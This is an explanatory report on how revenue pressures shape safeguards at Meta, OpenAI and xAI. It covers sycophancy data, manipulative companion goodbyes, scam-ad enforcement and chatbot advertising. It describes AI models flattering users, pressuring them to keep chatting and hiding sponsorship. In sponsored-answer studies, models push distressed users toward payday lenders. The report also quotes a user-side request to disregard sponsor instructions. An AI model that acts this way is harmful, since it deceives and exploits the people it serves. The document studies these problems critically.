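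Chatbots seem too ready to approve of users who ask for personal advice. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarises an experiment published in *Science* in March 2026, which compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The people approved of what the user had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit stories in which most readers had blamed the writer.

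Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), the classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

These tests don't track one model over time. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский reports on a Stanford project that retested known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown.

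### Whether flattery and longer chats pay

Evidence on whether flattery keeps customers is mixed. In the *Science* study's experiments, which involved 2,405 people, users of a flattering chatbot were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise after a single conversation, yet they trusted the chatbot more and wanted to use it again. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that people who could keep or switch their chatbot showed no preference for the flattering one. People's actual choices are more closely tied to a company's revenue than their stated wishes are, but that experiment didn't centre on personal quarrels, where people may value support more.

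Clumsy attempts to hold on to users can backfire. De Freitas and colleagues showed the goodbye messages to another 1,137 people and asked, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. A neutral goodbye scored 46, a chatbot that begged the user to stay scored 70, and one that pretended to grab the user's arm scored 74. But the curiosity line, which had kept people longest, scored 43, no worse than the neutral goodbye. A company that tracked cancellations would therefore have a reason to drop the begging but keep the curiosity line.

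High ratings don't necessarily mean high use, either. People kept chatting after manipulative goodbyes without enjoying it, so they might well have given those replies a thumbs-down. Training on ratings could remove manipulative goodbyes while encouraging flattery, and training on the number of messages could encourage manipulative goodbyes while reducing flattery. Neither ratings nor message counts measure revenue, and a company could raise both while losing money.

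Extra messages also cost money to answer. If each answer brought in 0.2 cents of ad revenue and cost 0.1 cents to compute, the roughly 3.4 extra messages that the curiosity line produced would earn a company about a third of a cent per person. At a computing cost of 0.3 cents per answer, the company would lose the same amount. On a flat monthly subscription, extra answers bring in no immediate revenue and pay off only if they make the person more likely to renew.

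Subscription companies still have a reason to want habitual users. Replika and Character.ai sold premium features and carried no ads when the researchers tested them, and more than a quarter of the chatbots' goodbyes were manipulative.

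## How much platforms spend on enforcement, and what revenue they will give up

Cutting the enforcement budget weakens safeguards without changing any published rule. Internal Meta documents about scam advertising are the best evidence of how an ad-funded company sets that budget.

### Enforcement as a budget decision

A company that cares only about profit will take the next step in enforcement as long as

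$$\Delta S + \Delta R < \Delta F + \Delta U + \Delta A$$

The left side is the cost of the step, where $\Delta S$ is spending on staff and systems and $\Delta R$ is lost revenue, including revenue from honest customers blocked by mistake. The right side is what the step saves, where $\Delta F$ is the drop in expected fines and legal costs, $\Delta U$ is the value of users who would otherwise leave, and $\Delta A$ is the value of advertisers who would otherwise leave.

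Suppose a new review team would cost $1 million a year and remove scam ads that bring in $9 million. It would also reduce expected fines by $2 million and keep users worth $3 million and advertisers worth $1 million. The company would give up $10 million to save $6 million, so it wouldn't hire the team. If a new law raised the saving in fines to $7 million, it would. The victims' losses don't enter the calculation unless they lead to a fine or drive users or advertisers away.

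When a platform removes an ad, it often loses less than that ad's revenue, because another advertiser takes the space. Fines can also affect enforcement less than their size suggests. If a company expects to pay $1 billion whatever it does, that fine gives it no reason to enforce more.

### What scam ads were worth to Meta

Reuters reported on the Meta documents in late 2025, in stories collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and dubious health products. According to one document, users saw an estimated 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud.

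Another Meta document estimated that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads of "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a celebrity or a brand. It said this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

That damning comparison sets total revenue against total fines, but the inequality concerns one additional enforcement step. The documents also contain figures for an example, verifying every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that reduction would be up to $7.9 billion, bringing the total to as much as about $9.9 billion. At that upper estimate, even if verification had eliminated the whole $1 billion in expected penalties, it would also have had to prevent about $8.9 billion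 in losses from departing users and advertisers to pay for itself within a year.

Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. It also calculated that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. Under such rules, universal verification might have roughly paid for itself, though these are upper estimates and verification wouldn't stop every scam.

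Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads. Meta later found a lower figure but declined to give it. Stone also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% over 18 months, and denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced.

The fall in reports is some evidence of improvement, but people may also stop reporting if nothing is done about their reports. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports it received each week about scammers messaging users. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, while Meta had removed 134 million pieces of scam ad content by that point in 2025. Removals are also a poor measure, since a company can remove more scam ads because it receives more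 of them. Meta's staff concluded from fraudsters' online discussions that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google.

The documents also suggest that concern about advertisers affected which scams Meta went after. In 2022, Meta told staff to concentrate on fraudsters posing as celebrities and major brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. It classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem.

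### Bans, higher prices and strikes

Meta banned advertisers only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. This high threshold doesn't by itself prove that Meta was protecting its revenue. A company that ignored revenue would choose the same threshold if it thought that banning an honest business was 19 times as bad as missing a fraudster, since 0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19. A company could hold that view in good faith because some small businesses depend on these ads.

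Meta charged likely scammers below the cut-off more to win ad auctions, a measure it called "penalty bids". For example, an auction might charge the winner just enough to beat the runner-up and count a suspect's bid at half its value. An honest shop bids $6 in two such auctions. In the first, a suspect bids $10, which counts as $5 and loses, so the company earns $5 from the shop instead of $6 from the suspect. In the second, a suspect bids $14, which counts as $7 and wins, but the suspect must pay $12 instead of $6, because a suspect's $12 counts as only $6. Across both auctions, the company shows one scam ad instead of two and earns $17 instead of $12.

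Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, objects that the penalty gives Meta a reason to accept risky ads, because Meta profits from the extra amount scammers pay. But according to Stone, tests after the launch showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue. If so, the penalty probably cost Meta less than banning the same advertisers would have.

Meta was also more lenient with advertisers who spent more. It didn't block a small advertiser until it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed active. Large advertisers run more ads and so get more mistaken flags, which could justify a higher limit, but it's hard to see how it could justify one that high.

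### The revenue guardrail

In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February document. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit counted revenue lost from legitimate ads blocked by mistake as well as from scam ads. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

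Uren compares the $135 million in revenue that the team could give up with the $16 billion a year from ads for scams and banned goods, but the $135 million limit covered only six months. If such ads still brought in 10% of revenue, they earned about $9 billion in that period, so the team could give up around 1.5% of that amount.

Meta nevertheless planned to cut these ads from 10.1% of revenue in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a drop nearly 19 times the size of the guardrail. The planned cut and the guardrail are compatible if other teams were to make much of the cut, or if Meta expected honest advertisers to buy most of the freed ad space. The guardrail therefore limited how quickly one team could reduce scams, but it didn't stop Meta from reducing them. Mistaken and correct blocks counted equally against the team's allowance.

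### When Meta enforced more, and when it stopped

Chinese companies can't reach customers at home through Facebook, but they spent over $18 billion in 2024 on Meta ads aimed at people abroad. Meta calculated that 19% of that revenue came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

Meta then asked the team to pause, after what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). It later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

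Meta had halved the fraud within months, which weakens the defence that fraud on this scale was too hard to stop but doesn't prove that Meta disbanded the team because of revenue. A later exchange gives more direct evidence that revenue influenced enforcement. In May 2025, staff found 800 Chinese ad accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly through agencies with special protection from Meta's automatic removals. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high." Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of those ads, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said the numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

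Taiwan's government required platforms to verify all advertisers, and regulators told Meta to expect a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff worked out that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Because the fine applied to each ad, every scam ad Meta stopped saved it money, which a lump-sum penalty wouldn't have done.

Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads have fallen by 96%, though it had also introduced its own detection software and a reporting site. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Meta also found that its system showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries, which moved the harm there and recovered much of the revenue. A national rule can therefore cost the company little and look effective to the regulator, even though it reduces scam ads less worldwide than in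 the country that adopted it.

### What has changed since the leak

Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would supply 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It also said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. When The Record asked why the target wasn't 100%, Meta answered that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". Meta says the remaining 10%, which is about $20 billion a year at its current revenue, will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

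Courts have so far given Meta some protection from lawsuits over scam ads. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudsters' property ads in June 2026. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that another judge dismissed two proposed class actions by investors who had lost nearly $30 million, because federal securities law appeared to bar their state claims.

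Public authorities have also sued Meta. Santa Clara County in California sued in May over false advertising and unfair business practices, citing the leaked documents, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, report that the state wants Meta to pay penalties and hand over its gains from the ads. Meta called the suit "unfounded". If courts regularly ordered Meta to hand over such gains, removing a scam ad would no longer cost it any revenue it could expect to keep.

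On December 3, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. The Commission asked for measures such as advertiser verification and better training and resources for human reviewers (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion.

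Meta's estimate of $1 billion in penalties looks low compared with the amounts in its other cases. In August it agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly all US states over child safety, and in October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for misleading users about privacy (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Neither case concerned scam ads. Meta expects to win its appeal in New Mexico, and its shares rose 2% after the order.

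### Budgets and staff for moderating posts

A platform earns money directly from a scam ad, but it earns money from an abusive post only if the post keeps people looking at ads. Companies disclose more about their spending on policing posts, but they decide what counts toward the total. In 2019, Facebook said it would spend more than $3.7 billion on safety and security that year, about 5% of its revenue. Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that the company had spent around $5 billion the previous year, or just under 4%. The smaller share doesn't necessarily mean weaker enforcement, since software costs don't have to grow as fast as revenue.

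In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme, allowed more kinds of insulting speech and stopped using software to look for less serious violations before anyone reported them. For the following quarter, Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta partly blamed a spike in bullying posts in March. These percentages leave out posts that the new rules allow. Zuckerberg presented the change as a return to free expression two weeks before Donald Trump took office, and politics may explain it better than ad revenue does.

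The number of moderators varies widely among companies that depend on ads. In their first reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, in late 2023, YouTube listed 16,974 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and X 2,294. The companies may have counted differently, but gaps this large suggest that the source of revenue doesn't determine how many people a platform employs to enforce its rules.

X reported almost 20% fewer moderators in its next report, and the number of EU languages they covered fell from 11 to 7. Australia's online safety regulator found that X had cut its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55 after Musk's takeover. X made these cuts while advertisers were leaving, even though winning them back would have been a reason to hire. Musk was cutting staff across the company at the time, so the cuts are weak evidence that advertising loosens enforcement.

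Platforms are also replacing reviewers with AI. In 2025, TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk as it shifted work to AI and to other offices. It said automated systems already took down more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. NPR reported the same year that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new features, including some on AI safety and risks to young people. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions.

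Cheaper review should lead a profit-seeking company to enforce more because it lowers $\Delta S$, but it doesn't change $\Delta R$. Meta's guardrail limited how much revenue enforcement could cost the company, and a team that has reached such a limit can't remove more ads, even if it can find them cheaply.

### How far this applies to AI products

Meta's documents concern ads and accounts, not the output of generative models. When Meta blocks a scam advertiser, it loses that advertiser's payments. When a chatbot refuses a request, the company mostly loses money indirectly, because people use the chatbot less. That loss is harder to measure, so a company may struggle to set a revenue guardrail, or limit on lost revenue, for refusals. It could more easily limit how many users or messages it is willing to lose to a stricter filter.

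Ad enforcement and generative AI safeguards overlap most closely in the software that helps advertisers write ads. A Reuters reporter tested Meta's rules with an ad promising returns of 10% a week. Meta's Advantage+ tool offered ten AI-generated variants, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system." A generative model wrote scam-like text for a paying advertiser, and a refusal could have cost Meta a sale. One test doesn't show how often this happens, or that Meta loosened the tool to earn more.

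Evidence on AI safety budgets is thin and mostly concerns computing power and staff. According to Meta's documents, around 2023 the company put so much of its computing power into virtual reality and AI that safety staff had to restrict their own use. Press reports have put xAI's safety team at a handful of people. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control future, more capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team did long-term research and did not work on the filters and refusals that users encounter. OpenAI also had no advertisers at the time, so competition with product teams for scarce computing power is a more likely explanation for the shortfall than advertising.

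## Advertising inside chatbot answers

A chatbot company can sell advertisers space beside an answer or influence over the answer itself. Suppose someone asks which running shoes suit flat feet. If the company sells only the space, the chatbot compares shoes as it otherwise would, and a labelled box underneath promotes one brand. In a *sponsored answer*, the model favours a paying company, perhaps by praising its shoe more warmly or leaving out a cheaper one. Ads beside an answer can leave every content safeguard unchanged, but a sponsored answer works against the model's training to give honest advice and may also override the safeguards that stop it from recommending harmful products.

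In May 2026 the largest companies sold only ad space, at least according to their own documents, which Qiu and Mei (2026) compared in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. Microsoft put ads below Copilot's answer, with a line explaining how the ad related to the conversation. Google showed ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summaries on its search page. The AI search company Perplexity said advertisers couldn't pay to appear in its product listings, and Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude.

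### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI explained its ad system in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the steps. If someone asks ChatGPT to help plan a camping trip, the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It uses them to retrieve possible matches from an index of ads, such as ads for tents, campsites and perhaps wedding marquees. A language model trained for the task then interprets the conversation and nominates candidates, and it can leave out irrelevant ads such as those for marquees.

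Other software checks each candidate ad for eligibility, relevance and engagement, and applies OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting and budget. An auction, not the language model, then picks the winner and sets the price. A final check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. ChatGPT shows the winning ad below its reply, after a neutral introduction that another model writes.

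Because the auction weights bids by relevance, the highest bidder doesn't always win. OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. Suppose a tent shop bids $3 and has a relevance score of 0.8, while a travel insurer bids $5 and scores 0.4. If the auction multiplies bid by relevance, as ad auctions commonly do, the shop wins by 2.4 to 2.0. It pays $2.50, just enough to match the insurer's 2.0.

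The ad services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the replies, so a fault on the ad side doesn't delay an answer. The separation also makes OpenAI's statement that ads don't influence answers more credible, because the model can write replies without information about which companies are bidding.

The conversation determines which ads appear, and the chatbot's model writes half of it. A company could train that model on ad revenue, or on some measure that rises with it. The model might then learn to steer people towards subjects that attract high bids from advertisers, even if it never saw an ad. There is no sign that OpenAI trains its models this way. Keeping the ad code separate from the model wouldn't prevent such steering, and users couldn't tell from the screen whether it was happening.

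### Looser rules for ads

OpenAI set fairly tight rules for ChatGPT's first ads, in February. It kept ads away from minors and from subjects such as health and politics, and promised guardrails against narrow targeting. It said that if several advertisers matched a chat, the most relevant would appear first. It also said it would expand "as safeguards mature", which left it room to change the rules.

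OpenAI has since widened the programme several times. In late March it reported that the ads had not affected its measures of user trust, and it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring ad-tech firms to make ChatGPT ads talk back* (2026) reported that the ads had by then reached fewer than a fifth of eligible users and that OpenAI was working on ads that could respond to the user. In May OpenAI opened the programme to small businesses through a self-service tool. By the end of August, advertisers could target people by location and use custom audiences, which are typically lists of a company's existing customers. OpenAI also began accepting some health and finance ads that month.

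The programme had reached 89 countries by October. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers were also bidding through software from two outside companies.

These changes all loosened the rules on who may buy ads, where the ads run and how advertisers choose an audience, without changing what ChatGPT will say. A lender's ad can appear below a reply that warns against borrowing, and ChatGPT can still refuse every request it refused before. Neither OpenAI's announcements nor the independent research on its ads shows that the model became more permissive after February.

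Looser ad rules could still create pressure to change the model later, because once ads can appear near a subject, OpenAI has a new reason to prolong conversations about it.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned when the ad test began and explained why in a *New York Times* essay. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones wouldn't, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. Hitzig compared this with Facebook's history and pointed out that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs.

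An insider's resignation deserves some weight, but the essay is a forecast, and events so far have only partly matched it. The rules on targeting and on who may advertise have loosened within months, though ads have stayed separate from answers as far as outsiders can see.

That separation may come under pressure too. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that advertisers will be content with a labelled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in its personal replies. It quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, who wrote in January that conversation lets people "go beyond static messages and links". In August, OpenAI said it would explore ways for businesses to deal with consumers "in more native ways". A conversational ad could still be clearly labelled, but it would resemble an answer much more closely than a boxed ad does.

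### What an audit of ChatGPT's ads found

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) write in *Ads for Agents* that they know of only one independent audit of a deployed chatbot's ads. The auditors discuss who sees ChatGPT's ads in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), and Communicate Online reports the figures in *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The team created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial groups, and ran more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts. It collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one ad for every 35 conversations.

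The ads were "clearly separated from the LLM's response text," and most promoted a company in general rather than a particular product. Retailers and information businesses accounted for about 57% of them.

Accounts simulating lower-income users were more likely to get ads. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2%, which compounds to about a third over $20,000. The auditors couldn't determine why, but advertisers' targeting or differences in what the simulated users talked about could explain it. They found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

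The audit supports OpenAI's account of where ads appear. It doesn't establish that ads leave the answers unaffected, because a biased answer could also appear above a labelled ad box. Testing whether ads affect answers would require comparing answers with and without ads, for instance across ChatGPT's tiers.

### What models do when told to favour sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested sponsored answers directly by setting up 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, they told each model that the site earned commission from certain airlines and suggested that it prioritise them, to see what it would do when it had a choice.

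Wu and colleagues tested models with simulated users who asked for help choosing a flight. The model could offer two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias toward particular brands wouldn't distort the result.

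Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The table gives results for five models. In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. The middle column counts only the replies in which the model still brought up a sponsored alternative.

| Model | Recommended the expensive flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship | Recommended a payday lender |
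|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

All of these models now have successors. Because every model got the same suggestion, the differences between them still show that a sentence in a system prompt can do much more damage in one product than in another.

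Models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time on average to users whose jobs suggested they were well off, compared with 49% for poorer users. They seem to have responded more to what the user could afford than to what the company would earn. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) varied both for GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the result by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. A company therefore wouldn't need to give its model a financial stake in the sale, because a polite request was enough to get the model to recommend the expensive flight.

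Averaged over models and conditions, 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored alternative didn't disclose the sponsorship. A customer in a shop, by contrast, knows who employs the assistant recommending a product. The missing disclosure matters even if, as one could argue, a travel site is entitled to promote its partners and a model that follows the site's instructions is working properly. The replies usually included prices, and Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five models to recommend the sponsored flight in the first test, but it almost never disclosed a sponsorship in the second. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the reverse pattern.

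The disclosure figures are less reliable than the others because a language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies from their own version of the test. Two flagged concealed sponsorship in about a third of the replies, and the other flagged it in 5%.

Rewriting the system prompt doesn't always stop models from favoring sponsored options. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, most models recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more in nearly every condition, often over 90% of the time.

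### Sponsors whose products do harm

Wu and colleagues also tested ten models on two other kinds of sponsor. In one test, the sponsors were study services, and a student asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve by itself. Every model solved the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a sponsor in 47% of its replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

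In the other test, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt asked the model to promote the lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, so a model that took the condition literally could have not mentioned them. Claude 4.5 Opus nearly always left them out, while the other nine models recommended them at least 60% of the time.

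This result is the most relevant to content safeguards. Developers train models not to steer people towards harm, but here one mild sentence about sponsors overrode that training. Claude's result suggests that the training can hold up. However, the loan test had no comparison run without sponsors. Some models might suggest a payday loan to a desperate person anyway, so the sponsorship may not explain all of the 60% or more.

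### A request that removes the effect

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, most of them small, and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They ran 100 trials per model in each experiment, far fewer than Wu and colleagues. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time and the two OpenAI models 53.0%, so the effect isn't limited to the models tested originally.

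They then added a short request to the user's message, trying four versions.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

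The paper's title credits the table, but the most effective request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest flight, so it is unsurprising that models did so. The request to disregard instructions about sponsors is better evidence, because it worked nearly as well without specifying which flight to pick. Users have no reason to add any of the four requests unless they suspect that something is wrong.

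Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for comparisons, and expect price-comparison services to limit how much sponsors can overcharge. They make an exception for harmful products. In their version of the loan test, the open models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. They argue that a person in financial distress can't shop around, so the model's safety training is the only protection.

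That exception is an argument rather than a finding, because they tried the added requests only on flights. Their count is also rough, because it included any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it advised against such a loan. They checked 30 replies and estimated the resulting error at below 2%, but that sample is too small to establish a figure that low. Even with a larger error, most of the replies would still be promotions.

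Both studies put the sponsors' names and the request to favour them into the system prompt of the model that writes the answer. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT separate models handle the ads and the replying model gets no such request, so neither study tests ChatGPT's ads as OpenAI describes them. The experiments apply more closely to a shop or travel site that builds an assistant on someone else's model and tells it which products to promote. They also show that a few lines in a system prompt, with no retraining, could turn a chatbot with separate ads into one that gives sponsored answers. Neither study tests favouritism that a company trains into the model, which might be harder for a user to override.

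### Which forms of influence are hard to detect

A recommendation for a $1,300 flight is easy to question when a similar one costs $600. Most advice offers no such check. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the change that a paid intervention makes to the chance that a product is recommended or chosen:

$$\text{influence} = P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\emptyset), u, c)$$

Here $x$ is the product, $u$ the user's preferences, $c$ the conversation, $\pi$ the intervention, such as an instruction to favour a sponsor, and $\emptyset$ no intervention. If a chatbot recommends a certain treadmill in 30% of conversations with the instruction and 10% without it, the influence is 20 percentage points. Users see only the answer they got, so they can't work out the second term.

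Qiu and Mei sort influence into four tiers, each harder to detect than the one before.

| Tier | Example | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Product mention | The answer names a sponsor's treadmill | Search answers for the product |
| Framing | A tired person hears about vitamin deficiency instead of sleep and exercise, because supplement makers paid | Compare with answers the model gives without the sponsor |
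| Redirection | An assistant searches one travel site and ignores the others | Work out whether the suggestion caused the later purchase |
| Preference shaping | Over months of chats, the assistant makes one brand seem the natural choice | Follow users over a long period |

People often miss even product mentions in a chatbot's replies. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which 49% of users failed to notice ads within the replies. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots tried to sell people particular books. Participants detected the bias with about 18% accuracy when the researchers told the model to persuade but not to hide it, and with 9.5% accuracy when they told it to conceal its intent. Most participants kept their choice even after the researchers revealed the persuasion.

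Labels help less in a conversation than on a web page. In the user study *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), many more participants asked the chatbot about its ads, or told it to stop showing them, than clicked the link that disclosed the advertising. If the chatbot couldn't answer such questions honestly, those people would remain uninformed, whatever the link said.

When advertisers pay to influence how a reply is framed, there may be no particular sentence to label as an ad. Economists have proposed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the probability of each word in a reply. In a simplified version, a luxury resort's preferred model might give the word "resort" a 60% chance of coming next, and a hostel's might give it 15%. If the resort bids twice as much as the hostel, the auction could give the resort's model twice the weight, so the word would have a 45% chance. The whole reply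 would then lean towards the resort. Qiu and Mei found no public sign that any company sells answers this way.

Biased framing doesn't prove that anyone paid the chatbot company, either. Website owners can rewrite their pages so that chatbots cite them more often. In one experiment that Qiu and Mei describe, the increase was up to about 40%. In another, manipulated web pages made Bing's chatbot 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target camera. An auditor who finds favouritism would still have to determine whether it came from a sponsor, outside manipulation or the model's ordinary training.

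Redirection matters more as chatbots become agents that search and buy for people. If an assistant checks only one travel site, the user never learns what the others offered. Perplexity's "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", which it has reportedly dropped, are one of the few examples of paid redirection in a real product.

Ads can also reach an agent through the outside tools it uses, even if the chatbot company sells no ads. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that supply tools to AI agents and found evidence of advertising in 579 of them (0.57%), so the practice is still rare. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for.

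A tool's owner may gain by leaving sponsored content unlabelled. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which AI shopping agents rated products lower when they were labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those that the platform endorsed. Pouryousef and colleagues measured what the tools send to agents, not the agents' answers to users. A chatbot company could keep its own ads strictly separate from its answers and still pass on other companies' ads, because its model can't reliably disclose a sponsorship that is missing from the tool's output.

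There is little direct evidence that real products shape users' preferences. Experiments have found that conversations with chatbots can change political attitudes and weaken belief in conspiracy theories, so lasting commercial influence is plausible. One simple route is a note stored in an agent's memory that the user "prefers" a certain airline. The note would affect every later booking at no further cost to the sponsor, and the user might mistake it for their own preference.

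## Grok on X: loosened image and companion rules

Elon Musk controls both the training of the chatbot Grok and X, the ad-funded social network where many of Grok's replies appear. During 2025, Grok's developer, xAI, relaxed its limits on sexual content in several ways. Around New Year 2026, Grok posted millions of sexualised pictures on X, many of them altered photos of real women, and thousands appeared to show children.

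The main source on the decisions to loosen Grok's rules is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Musk and xAI didn't answer their detailed questions.

### Companions and sexual material in 2025

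In spring 2025, xAI asked the staff who helped shape Grok's replies to sign a waiver accepting that the job would expose them to sexual, violent and offensive material. Musk left a US government post in May and became a constant presence at xAI's offices. In meeting after meeting, according to two people, he promoted a new metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok.

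Within weeks, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. The Post obtained Ani's instructions from the code of Grok's website. xAI had instructed the character to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion's instructions included "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question or a random story". When De Freitas and colleagues audited other companion apps, they couldn't tell whether the companies wanted their chatbots to cling to users, but xAI had written this behavior into Ani's instructions.

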